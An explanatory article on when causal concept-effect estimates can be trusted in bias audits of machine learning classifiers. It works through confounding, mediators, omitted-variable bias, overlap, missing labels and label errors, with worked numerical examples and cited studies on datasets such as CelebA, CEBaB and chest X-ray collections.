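# When causal concept-effect estimates can be trusted in audits of machine learning systems with partially annotated data

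## What is a causal concept effect, and what does an audit want from it?

A causal concept effect is how much a machine learning model's output, or an outcome recorded alongside the data, would change if one human-readable property of the input, called a concept, were different. Examples of concepts are glasses in a photo, work experience in a CV, and rude service in a restaurant review. Auditors, who check systems for bias or reliance on the wrong cues, care about this effect because most of their findings are causal claims. For example, an auditor who finds that a CV-screening tool marks women down is claiming that the same applicant would have scored higher as a man. Comparing the average scores of women and men is not enough to test this claim, because the two groups of CVs may differ in other ways that create or hide a gap.

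### Definitions and the causal graph

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the quantity its name. Write I for an image, f for the trained model, and C for a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0). Then

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E is an average over images. The do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks an intervention: someone sets the concept to the stated value, whatever would ordinarily have settled it. Without the "do", E[f(I) | C = 1] is just the average output over images that happen to contain the concept, together with whatever usually comes with it. For a model that outputs probabilities, a CaCE of 0.3 means that the output is 30 percentage points higher, on average, with the concept put in than with it taken out.

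An average can hide a good deal. If glasses raise the score of half the faces and lower the score of the other half by as much, the CaCE is zero. Hence the individual concept effect, ICaCE, which Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined for text:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here x is the text actually written, X is the text that would have been written under the intervention, and u is the circumstances behind both. For a restaurant review, X is what the same diner would have written about the same evening if the waiter had been polite instead of rude. Averaging over many inputs gives an estimate of the CaCE.

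Both formulas rest on a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it influences. In its simplest form the graph is

concepts → image or text → model output

Goyal and colleagues treat concepts as causes of the image, because objects, lighting and camera angle together produce the pixels. The model then computes its output from the pixels alone. An auditor with access to the model can run this last step as often as she likes, but for natural images nobody can write down the process that turns concepts into pixels. The meaning of the estimated effect also depends on that process. Pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene is one way to intervene on "car", and the process that puts cars into real street photographs is another, so the two can yield different effects for the same model.

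Concepts also often occur together, as streets with bicycles tend to have cars in them. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) add to the graph the unknown factors that shape the image but that the audit doesn't name, and assume that these are independent of the named concepts. If an unnamed factor is correlated with a named concept, their effects are mixed in the data.

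### The red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues built a small example in which they could compute the true CaCE. Each image contained one red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. They trained a network to classify the bar's orientation and treated colour as the concept. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training images, the network still made the same prediction when they changed only a bar's colour, so the CaCE of colour was 0.

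They then applied TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a widely used method from 2018. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with the concept from images without it, then calculates the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the score for a given class. For colour the share was 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues wrote that this was probably due to the correlation between colour and class. The formula may be another reason, because it uses only the sign of each response, so a sensitivity too small to change any prediction could be enough to produce a share of 1.0.

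They repeated this with other mixtures of colour and orientation. In the table, "plain difference" is the average output for one colour minus the average output for the other, with no intervention.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True CaCE | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
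| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 99% to 1%, colour did affect the output, and TCAV was again 1.0. An auditor with only that score could not tell this network from the one whose predictions stayed the same whatever the colour.

A little arithmetic shows where the plain difference goes wrong, and how adjustment repairs it. Take 1,000 bars, half of each orientation, with the 90/10 colouring, and a network that reads orientation perfectly. It outputs "vertical" for 450 of the 500 green bars and for 50 of the 500 red ones, a difference of 0.8. Orientation is the confounder here, a factor that influences both the concept (the designers picked the colour by it) and the output. Adjustment means comparing examples that share the same value of the confounder and then averaging over its values:

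effect = Σ over z of { E[Y | C = 1, Z = z] − E[Y | C = 0, Z = z] } × P(Z = z)

with Y the output and Z the confounder. Among horizontal bars the network outputs "vertical" for none of the green ones and none of the red ones, and among vertical bars for all of both. Both differences are zero, and so is their average.

The sum works only because the data contain 50 green horizontal bars and 50 red vertical ones. If every horizontal bar were red, there would be no green horizontal bars to compare them with. This condition, called overlap, requires every value of the concept to occur at every value of the variables adjusted for.

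Concept effects are harder to estimate for real photographs. Goyal and colleagues doubted that standard adjustment could work for them, because usually nobody can list all the factors that link a concept to the rest of the image. An auditor can't adjust for the pixels instead, because the concept affects them.

### Effects on the model and effects on the outcome

So far the thing affected has been the model's output. Audits also ask about outcomes that no model produced, such as a human label, a hiring decision or a diagnosis. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* has both uses in view, auditing classifiers and assessing bias in image datasets. The formula is the same with Y in place of f(I), but the auditor's position is much weaker. She can feed a model an altered CV and read off the new score. She cannot go back and ask last year's hiring committee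 what it would have decided, so for outcomes she depends on the recorded data and on adjustment. (Querying the model brings its own difficulty, which is to make an altered input that differs only in the concept and its consequences.)

Bjøru and colleagues insist on separating the true attribute from the classifier's prediction in the causal graph. The image always causes the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to say that the image causes the true attribute, because a photograph does not make anyone young. Youth is a concept upstream of the image, while the classifier's output "young" is downstream of the image and may be wrong.

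CEBaB reports concept effects on both human ratings and a model's predictions. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them so that one aspect of the meal changed and the rest stayed the same, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people rated each text from one to five stars. The researchers also trained BERT, a language model, to predict the rating. Changing the service from negative to positive raised the human rating by 0.98 stars on average and the model's prediction by 1.42. For ambiance the figures were 0.93 and 1.27. They were closer for food (1.84 and 1.90) and noise (0.72 and 0.75). Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, which is true of their order. But an audit that used the human figure for service would understate the effect on the model by almost half a star. Part of that gap could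 arise because the two averages may come from different reviews.

In the human ratings, going from negative service to no mention of service was worth 0.91 stars, and going from no mention to positive was worth another 0.53. The two steps add up to 1.44, yet the direct change from negative to positive was worth 0.98. The totals would have to match if every average were taken over the same reviews, but each comparison draws on a different set of edited pairs. "The effect of service" therefore specifies only one of the four parts of a target quantity, the exact effect that an audit sets out to estimate. The four parts are the concept, the contrast between two of its values, the outcome and the population.

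Researchers still measure the effects of concepts on model output. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models (2026)* uses these effects as its main way to evaluate networks that control aircraft through named concepts such as climbing and diving. It counts a network as faithful when the concepts that are inactive in a given situation account for almost none of the effect.

### When one concept changes another

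Suppose an auditor wants to measure the effect of gender on a CV score. Gender may influence education, and education influences the score, so the auditor has to decide whether education should stay fixed when gender changes.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) specifies a complete artificial world in which this question has an exact answer. In its CV-screening data, gender, race and age determine education, apart from random noise. Education then affects work experience, certificates, volunteering and socioeconomic status. A candidate's quality depends equally on education, volunteering, certificates and work experience. Gender does not appear in the equation for quality. A concept that lies on the path between cause and outcome, as education does here, is called a mediator.

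The total effect of gender is the change in the outcome when gender changes and the mediators respond as they naturally would. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when gender changes but the mediators keep the values they would have had without that change. In this world the direct effect on quality is zero by construction, while the total effect is 0.369 on the scale that Toker and colleagues use, which adds up the absolute changes across the outcome classes. They compute a total effect by holding the confounders fixed and letting the mediators vary. An auditor who controls for education when estimating the total effect removes the part of the effect that passes through education.

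Here too, a model's output is a separate target. GPT-4o wrote the CVs from the full list of concepts and was told to mention each item of personal information, so the text states the candidate's gender. A screening model can react to that mention even though gender has no direct effect on quality. The total effect of gender was 0.432 for DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Toker and colleagues trained on these CVs, and 0.208 for GPT-4o, which they used without training. Neither figure shows how much of the effect came through education and how much through the stated gender. An auditor asking whether the tool reacts to gender itself needs the direct effect, while one asking what difference being a woman makes to an applicant's prospects needs the total effect.

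The choice of graph can determine whether an estimated effect accounts for most of a gap between groups or almost none of it. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) uses Adult, a set of US census records that includes whether a person earns more than $50,000. One analysis treated education as a confounder (it was a mediator in the CV world) and weekly working hours as a mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to be in the low-income group, and the direct effect of gender made up about 16 of those points. Another analysis treated relationship status and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The raw gap was then 17.4 points, of which the total effect of gender was 0.5. The other 97% of the gap counted as spurious, meaning it came from confounding.

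I would not rely on that second result, and an auditor shouldn't either. The relationship field in the Adult data includes the values "husband" and "wife". Nearly all the husbands are men and nearly all the wives are women, so overlap nearly fails for those values. It is also hard to see how being a wife could come before gender rather than after it.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems (2026)* reports the opposite case. On German Credit, a set of loan records, the rate of favourable decisions differed between the sexes by 0.087, while the estimated direct effect of sex was 0.204. The paper concludes that such gaps systematically understate the harm when other, legitimate features partly mask a direct effect. That may well be right for masked effects, but an auditor looking at a raw gap does not know whether it hides a masked effect or resembles the second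 Adult analysis. A raw gap can err in either direction, which is a good reason to accept the argument in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness (2026)* that an effective audit needs the formal language of causality.

### Two forms of partial annotation

All of this assumes that someone has labelled the concepts. Labels cost money, and people usually build datasets for purposes other than an audit.

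An unrecorded concept is one that matters but has no label on any example. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, came without labels for chest drains. A drain is a tube that lets air out of the chest after a lung has collapsed, a condition called pneumothorax, so drains appear mostly in patients who have already been diagnosed. Classifiers use drains as a cue for the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result for a network trained on another collection, NIH-CXR14. The network's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without drains. The labels that came with the images were not enough to make this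 comparison.

Unlabelled examples lack a label for a concept that is labelled in other examples from the same dataset. NIH-CXR14 now contains such examples. It has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and came with labels for 14 diseases but not for drains. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) later added drain labels. Two of the researchers, neither with medical training, went through 3,709 images, and the team kept the 3,543 on which both were certain. These make up about 3% of the collection, and all of them were already labelled "pneumothorax", so the new labels include no images of patients without the disease for comparison.

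In the training data for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models (2026)*, each passage of text has labels only for concepts it contains, so a missing label may mean that the concept is absent or that nobody recorded it. The researchers treat concepts with missing labels as unlabelled.

How much missing labels matter depends on the target quantity. Suppose an auditor wants to know how strongly a collapsed lung affects a classifier's output. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat the collapsed lung, so the drain is a mediator. Estimating the total effect doesn't require drain labels, but estimating the direct effect does. If she asks about the drain's effect instead, the collapsed lung becomes a confounder, and she has labels for it. But the severity of the patient's illness may also have influenced both the decision to insert a drain and the look of the rest of the image, and no label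 records that severity.

An unrecorded confounder of this kind is the hardest case, and researchers sometimes create one on purpose to study it. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding (2026)* uses CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, with "young" as the concept, "heavy makeup" as the outcome and the label "attractive" hidden. The observed rate of heavy makeup was 0.46 among faces not labelled young, but the rate would have been 0.33 under an intervention that set "young" to absent.

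### What any estimate assumes

Whatever the method, an estimate of a concept effect needs the following to hold, at least approximately.

- The change has a definite meaning. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay put, which fails when concepts exclude each other. If other concepts are supposed to move along with it, the auditor has to say which.
- The causal graph is right about what comes before the concept and what comes after it, so that confounders and mediators do not trade places.
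- No confounder is missing from the adjustment, or something in the data stands in for it well enough. For an auditor who alters inputs and queries the model, the counterpart is that each alteration changes the concept and its consequences and nothing else.
- There is overlap between the values of the concept and the values of everything adjusted for.
- The labels are accurate, and the examples that lack them do not differ from the rest in ways that bear on the effect, unless the analysis corrects for the difference.
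- The examples resemble the population that the finding is about.

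## How large is the error when a relevant concept was never annotated?

When nobody has labelled a confounder, the error in the estimated effect is the product of two numbers: how much the confounder changes the output, and how much more common it is among examples that have the concept under study than among examples that lack it. The error is zero if either number is zero, but it can be several times the size of the effect if both are large.

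### Deriving the bias

Suppose the average output for an example is

E[Y | C, U] = a + bC + gU

where C is the concept under study, U is the unrecorded concept, and each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Adding C raises the output by b whatever the value of U, so b is the causal concept effect. Adding U raises it by g.

An auditor who has only C and Y can compare two averages. Among examples with the concept, a share P(U = 1 | C = 1) also has U, so

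E[Y | C = 1] = a + b + g × P(U = 1 | C = 1)

Among examples without the concept,

E[Y | C = 0] = a + g × P(U = 1 | C = 0)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a and leaves

raw difference = b + g × [P(U = 1 | C = 1) − P(U = 1 | C = 0)]

Everything after b is bias. Economists know it as omitted variable bias and epidemiologists as unmeasured confounding.

Auditors usually adjust for the concepts they have recorded, which changes the second factor, the gap in U. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* applies the same product to a hidden trait that might explain both divorce and poor schooling, and defines both factors among children with the same estimated chance of divorce. Likewise, the relevant gap in an audit is the one among examples with the same recorded concepts. Adjustment helps to the extent that it narrows the gap in U.

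A more flexible model does not remove the bias. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers a model fitted to X alone when the outcome is the sum of a function of X and a function of Z. The best-fitting function of X is the true effect of X plus the average effect of Z at that value of X. A larger network or more training brings the fit closer to this biased sum.

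### Glasses and age

Take a face classifier whose score is

0.10 + 0.05 × glasses + 0.40 × older age

and a collection of 10,000 photos, half of which show glasses. Older faces make up 70% of the photos with glasses and 20% of those without. Nobody has labelled age.

| Face | Photos | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Older, glasses | 3,500 | 0.55 |
| Older, no glasses | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Younger, glasses | 1,500 | 0.15 |
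| Younger, no glasses | 4,000 | 0.10 |

Within each age group, glasses add 0.05. But the photos with glasses average 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.43, and the photos without average 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.18. The raw difference is 0.25, five times the true effect. The formula also gives 0.05 + 0.40 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.25.

If nothing else affects the score, the 95% confidence interval for the raw difference is about 0.243 to 0.257. With 100 photos it would be about 0.18 to 0.32, and with a million about 0.249 to 0.251. All three intervals exclude the correct value, 0.05. A confidence interval accounts only for the error due to a limited number of photos, so adding photos makes the auditor more confident in an incorrect estimate.

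The 0.20 of bias depends on who is in the collection. If older faces were 45% of both groups, the same classifier would show a raw difference of 0.05. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, object to audits based on found photographs because such audits mix the algorithm's bias with the dataset's.

The simple formula assumes that glasses add the same amount at every age. If glasses add a further 0.10 on older faces, which make up 45% of the collection, the true average effect becomes 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.095. The raw difference becomes 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.32, so the error grows from 0.20 to 0.225. VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, derive a general class of bias formulas that covers many cases beyond the two-concept sum.

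Bias can also reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a second classifier scores the same photos as 0.10 − 0.05 × glasses + 0.40 × older age, so glasses lower every face's score by 0.05. The photos with glasses average 0.33 and the others still average 0.18. The raw difference is +0.15, and an auditor would report that the classifier favours people with glasses. The sign reverses whenever the bias has the opposite sign to the effect and is larger in magnitude.

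When the two are the same size, they cancel. For the first classifier, that would happen if older faces made up 40% of the photos with glasses and 52.5% of those without. The raw difference would be zero, and the auditor would clear the classifier even though it responds to glasses.

### Why the image does not settle the matter

Age is visible in every one of these photos, so adjusting for the photo itself looks like an easy way out. The causal graph explains why it fails:

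glasses → image → score

age → image

The image lies on the path from glasses to the score, as education lay on the path from gender to a candidate's quality. The classifier computes the score from the pixels, so photos with identical pixels get identical scores. An auditor who holds the whole image fixed therefore removes the effect she wants to measure. She also cannot compare photos with and without glasses this way, because two photos with the same pixels either both show glasses or both lack them. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, describe the same problem for writing. The words of a passage determine whether it is polite, so given the full text, the probability of politeness is 0 or 1 and there is no overlap.

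Holding most of the image fixed is hardly better. Suppose the auditor compresses each photo into a list of numbers and adjusts for those. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proves a limit on how much overlap can remain. If R is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach when predicting the concept from those numbers, then the share of examples whose probability of having the concept, given those numbers, lies between α and 1 − α is at most R/α.

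About 78% of the older faces and 27% of the younger ones wear glasses, so the best guess from age alone is wrong for a quarter of the photos, and both probabilities are well within the range 0.1 to 0.9. But if glasses can be predicted from the compressed photo with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of the photos can have a probability of glasses in that range. Most of the others have almost no comparable photo that differs in whether the person wears glasses.

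Neubrander and colleagues simulated documents in which certain words defined the concept and the true effect was 0.5. Without adjustment, the estimate was off by 0.110 on average. When they summarised each document by the topics in its full text, 99.98% of documents had an estimated probability of containing the concept below 0.1 or above 0.9, and weighting by those probabilities still left a bias of 0.090. Regression on the same topics reduced the bias to 0.019, probably because the simulated outcome was a weighted sum of the topics, so the regression could extrapolate safely to documents that had no counterpart. An auditor cannot be sure that a real classifier's output has this form.

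They also tried the opposite remedy, erasing every linear trace of the concept from the topics. This restored overlap, but the full bias of 0.110 returned. A confounder helps predict the concept, so a method that deletes whatever predicts the concept also deletes the confounder. Applied to the photos, it would remove age along with glasses. The auditor needs a summary that keeps age and drops glasses, and learning one from the photos requires further assumptions.

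### No unmeasured confounding is a claim about the list

An easier remedy is to pay people to label age, but the auditor first has to think of it. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* distinguishes confounders that investigators know about but could not measure from those they cannot identify. An audit that adjusts for recorded concepts assumes that neither kind exists. *Real Effect or Bias?* calls this assumption critical but unverifiable.

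In a second hypothetical world, the classifier ignores age and responds to glasses and lighting, and lighting in the photos is unrelated to glasses. With glasses on, a face scores 0.55 under 70% of lighting conditions and 0.15 under the rest. With glasses off, it scores 0.50 under 20% of lighting conditions and 0.10 under the rest. The table of glasses labels and scores is the same as before, but the true effect of glasses is now 0.25. Any statistic an auditor computes from the labels and scores is the same in both worlds, so she cannot use it to determine whether the effect is 0.05 or 0.25.

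Measures of how well the listed concepts account for the output can even mislead. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe one of these, the completeness score:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

A score of 1 means that the listed concepts predict the labels as well as the model does. The score can reveal that a concept is missing from the list. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the model's output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd, so leaving out one concept reduces the score from 1 to 0.

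Suppose the first face classifier flags every face scoring above 0.30, which means every older face, and all its decisions are correct. With glasses as the only listed concept, the best guess at the classifier's decision is right for 75% of photos. Chance is 50%, so completeness is 0.5. If older faces instead make up 99% of the photos with glasses and 1% of those without, glasses predict 99% of the decisions and completeness rises to 0.98. The raw difference also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.44, while the true effect is still 0.05. A stronger link between the listed concept and the missing one therefore raises completeness while making the effect estimate less accurate.

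A low score does not prove confounding either, because a missing concept that is equally common with and without glasses lowers the fit without changing the average effect. Support for the assumption comes from knowing how the photos were collected and what else tends to differ between people with and without glasses. Yeh and colleagues list discovering unknown confounding concepts among the field's open questions. An auditor who cannot rule out such concepts can still bound the bias they could cause. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) show in *Long Story Short* that a judgement about the most that omitted variables could explain is enough to do this.

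### An early treatment and what followed

Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, were early to include both a hidden confounder and an incomplete list of concepts in the causal graph of a concept-based model. They worked with concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from an image and then the label from those concepts. They were concerned that the surroundings in a photo affect the concept labels. One photo in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 bird photos with 312 annotated concepts, shows a pelagic cormorant in greenish light. The annotator marked its back as definitely green, although the average mark for that species is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

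In their graph the species causes the true concepts, which help to cause the image. A hidden factor u, such as the lighting, affects both the image and the recorded concepts:

recorded concept = true concept + effect of u

Bahadori and Heckerman assume that u is independent of the species. They can then use the species as an instrument, a variable related to the concept but not to the confounder. The method has three steps.

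1. Replace each concept label with its average for the species. Since u is independent of species, its effect averages out to a constant.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
3. Predict the species from the predicted concepts.

A separate arrow from species to image in the causal graph represents whatever the listed concepts leave out, so the method doesn't need a complete list. In simulations, the ordinary procedure remained biased no matter how large the sample was. On the bird photos, the share of images with the correct species among the model's top five predictions rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

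That gain is weak evidence that the method removed confounding. Averages computed within each species carry information about species, so they could improve species prediction even if u contributed nothing. Neither experiment compares an estimated concept effect with a known one.

The method would not correct the glasses estimate either, because age changes the score and so is not independent of it. If the auditor replaced each glasses label with the average label for faces with similar scores, high-scoring faces would get 0.78 and low-scoring faces 0.27. These averages would keep the link with age that she wants to remove, because 78% of older people and 27% of younger people wear glasses.

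Some later work only restates the idea. Yeh and colleagues add that the debiased concepts can never be fully complete, because the image may hold further predictive information. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the method in one sentence. Research on incomplete concept lists has since moved towards the practical question of whether a person can improve a model's prediction by correcting a concept the model got wrong. Researchers call such a correction an intervention, but it overwrites a value inside the model without changing the image.

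*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that several models stopped benefiting from corrections when the concept set was incomplete. With a complete set of 112 bird concepts, they could benefit again, though less than a standard bottleneck model. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) found that less complete concept sets were associated with more harm from corrections.

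The glasses example suggests one way this could happen. A model that predicts the score from glasses alone learns 0.18 + 0.25 × glasses. If it misses the glasses on a younger face whose true score is 0.15, it predicts 0.18, which is nearly right, and correcting the mistake raises the prediction to 0.43. The same correction helps for older faces, and it reduces the average squared error over all the photos with glasses. Verghese and colleagues define harm by the average, so their finding is about more than individual cases like this one.

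In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) hid one or two of the four labelled concepts in the CEBaB restaurant reviews and estimated individual effects with the S-learner, a regression on the remaining concepts. For a BERT classifier, the average distance between the estimated and actual change in output was 1.10 with one concept hidden and 1.29 with two.

Some of that increase may not come from confounding. A missing concept can make estimates for individuals wrong even when it leaves the average effect unbiased, because the S-learner subtracts the model's actual output for a review from the regression's prediction for the changed review. Suppose that older faces made up 45% of the photos both with and without glasses, so that age was not a confounder. The average score with glasses would be 0.33, and the difference between the two group averages would be exactly right. But for an older face without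 glasses, the S-learner would subtract the face's score of 0.50 from 0.33 and report an effect of −0.17, when the true effect is 0.05.

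## What if a concept is labelled for only some examples, or labelled by a model?

A concept labelled for only some examples is easier to handle than one with no labels, because the labelled examples show how the concept relates to the rest of the data. Whether an estimate from those examples holds for the whole dataset depends on why the other labels are missing.

### Why labels are missing

In the earlier example of 10,000 face photos, glasses add 0.05 to the classifier's score for a younger face and 0.15 for an older one, or 0.095 on average. Suppose every photo now has an age label but only some have a glasses label.

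If the annotators picked 1,000 photos by lottery, the labels are missing completely at random. An estimate from those photos, adjusted for age, is right on average. Its confidence interval is about 3.2 times as wide as it would be with all 10,000 labels.

Suppose the annotators labelled 80% of the older faces and 20% of the younger ones. A recorded variable, age, then explains which labels are missing, which statisticians confusingly call "missing at random". Older faces make up 77% of the labelled photos, so an estimate from those photos alone is 0.127. The auditor can correct this by averaging the two age-specific effects, weighted by the age shares of the whole collection, which restores the estimate to 0.095. This correction requires some labels in each group. The chest-drain labels in NIH-CXR14 cover only pneumothorax cases, so reweighting can't make up for the X-rays that had no chance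 of a drain label.

Labels can also be missing because of the concept's own value. Suppose that on younger faces heavy frames raise the score by 0.08, rimless glasses raise it by 0.02, and the two are equally common. If annotators leave photos with rimless glasses unlabelled because the glasses are hard to see, the labelled photos give an effect of 0.08 instead of 0.05, and the recorded data can't be used to correct the error.

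This kind of missingness doesn't always bias the estimated effect. Suppose the annotators labelled 90% of the photos with glasses and 30% of those without, whatever else was in the photo. If half the people in the whole collection wear glasses, 75% of those in the labelled photos would. The average score for each combination of age and glasses would still be right, and so would the effect, provided the auditor took the age shares from the whole collection. Bias arises when, among photos with the same age and the same glasses value, the chance of a label still depends on something related to the score. The auditor generally can't tell this from the recorded data, and so has to find out how the annotators chose which photos to label.

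### A blank is not an absence

Many datasets record a concept only where somebody found it, so a blank may not mean the concept is absent. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of reading every blank as "absent". Their model classifies images through named concepts, 4,751 of them for the photo collection ImageNet. They took the concept labels from OWLv2, an object detector, and queried it only about concepts that a language model had listed for the image's class. In the main version of their model, they set all other concepts to zero.

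People then checked 453 image-concept pairs. Of the concepts the detector had reported, 90.7% were present. Of the sampled concepts that were outside the queried list but had high activations, 72.9% were also present, so a blank doesn't verify that a concept is absent. The share of all blanks where the concept is present must be far lower, since most of the 4,751 concepts will be absent from any one photo.

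The problem did not show in classification accuracy, which was 81.91% for the main version, trained on zeros, and 81.44% for a version trained to ignore blanks. The accuracies diverged only when Shi and colleagues deleted the unqueried concepts from both versions. Accuracy then fell to 80.86% in the version that ignored blanks and rose to 86.46% in the version trained on zeros. The rise is probably not a usable gain, because the queried list depends on the image's true class, so deleting everything else partly reveals that class.

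The same dependence can distort estimates of concept effects. If blanks count as absences, the recorded value of a concept depends partly on the class, so an effect of the class can look like an effect of the concept. Shi and colleagues recommend treating blanks as unknown.

### How wrong labels change a difference

Let C be the true value of the concept, L the recorded value and Y the output. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of examples recorded as "present" in which the concept really is present. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the share recorded as "absent" in which it really is absent. Suppose the errors are non-differential, meaning that among examples with the same true value, a wrong label is unrelated to the output. Each recorded group is then a mixture of the two true groups:

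E[Y | L = 1] = PPV × E[Y | C = 1] + (1 − PPV) × E[Y | C = 0]

E[Y | L = 0] = (1 − NPV) × E[Y | C = 1] + NPV × E[Y | C = 0]

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true difference

If both values are 0.9, the auditor sees 80% of the true difference.

PPV and NPV depend on how common the concept is, so the shrinkage varies between groups. In the simpler face classifier, glasses add 0.05 at every age. Suppose annotators labelled only a random half of the photos that show glasses, and the auditor reads every blank as "no glasses". PPV is then 1, while NPV is 0.84 among younger faces, where glasses are rare, and 0.36 among older faces, where they are common. The estimated effect is 0.042 for younger faces and 0.018 for older faces, and the age-adjusted average is 0.031 instead of 0.05.

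CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, shows how large such errors can be. Its creators wrote only that a professional labelling company had annotated the images. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) adds that the documentation contains little about how annotators resolved ambiguous cases. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people re-label at least 500 images for each recorded value of 12 attributes and agree on the correct answer. The last column below applies the formula to the error rates from that study.

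| Attribute | Wrong when recorded as present | Wrong when recorded as absent | Share of a difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Grey hair | 17.0% | 3.8% | 79% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 78% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 60% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 56% |
| Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% | 39% |

Some of these errors may be disagreements about the task. Wu and colleagues judged cropped faces, and a necklace may be visible only in the full picture.

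They chose the 12 attributes because two annotators had agreed on them for at least 95% of 1,000 images. The annotators agreed less often on the other 28. They disagreed on 169 images for "young", 181 for "heavy makeup" and 377 for "attractive", the three labels in the hidden-confounder experiment described earlier. For "high cheekbones" they disagreed on 512, about as many as coin flips would produce. An error rate means little for such attributes until someone defines them more precisely.

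Other checks of CelebA give overall figures. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), human evaluators judged 85% of CelebA's annotations correct. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimates that about 15% of CelebA's images, or some 30,000, have an error in the subset of tags studied. These are different results, because the first figure counts annotations and the second counts images. An auditor could not learn from either one that the eyeglasses label is good and the necklace label is nearly useless.

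Label errors also carry over to models trained on the labels. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a network trained on corrected labels for "mouth slightly open" had an F1 score 10.18% higher than one trained on the original labels. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

When label errors are related to the output, the shrinkage formula no longer applies and the bias can go either way. Suppose glasses have no effect on a classifier's score, but lighting does: well-lit faces score 0.6 and dim ones 0.2. Half the photos show glasses, and half are dim, both with and without glasses. A labelling model misses glasses in 20% of the dim photos that show them and makes no other errors, so its overall accuracy is 95%. The photos it labels "glasses" are then more often well lit than the rest, and they average 0.422 against 0.382. An auditor using these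 labels would estimate an effect of +0.04. If the model instead missed glasses in 20% of the well-lit photos that show them, because of glare, her estimate would be −0.04.

When a confounder's label contains errors, adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding. Suppose the age label in the original collection is right for 90% of older faces and 90% of younger faces. Adjusting for it gives an estimated effect of 0.137, compared with a raw difference of 0.25 and a true effect of 0.05.

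In *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) studied wrong outcome labels in an experiment where confounding was not an issue. They put one of two kinds of microparticle, chosen at random, on an ant and filmed it to see whether its two nestmates groomed it. Experts labelled all 44 ten-minute videos, which gave a reference value for the effect. The researchers then trained 6,480 models on subsets of these labels and estimated the effect from the models' outputs.

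Among models with a balanced accuracy above 0.95 (the average of the accuracy on frames with grooming and on frames without), the estimated effect was off by up to 50% in either direction. Cadei and colleagues also show that if a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bias can reach ε divided by the share of examples in the smaller treatment group. For example, if 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, all 50 errors could fall in one group of 500 frames and be in the same direction, shifting that group's average by 0.10. If the smaller group had 100 frames, the shift could be 0.50.

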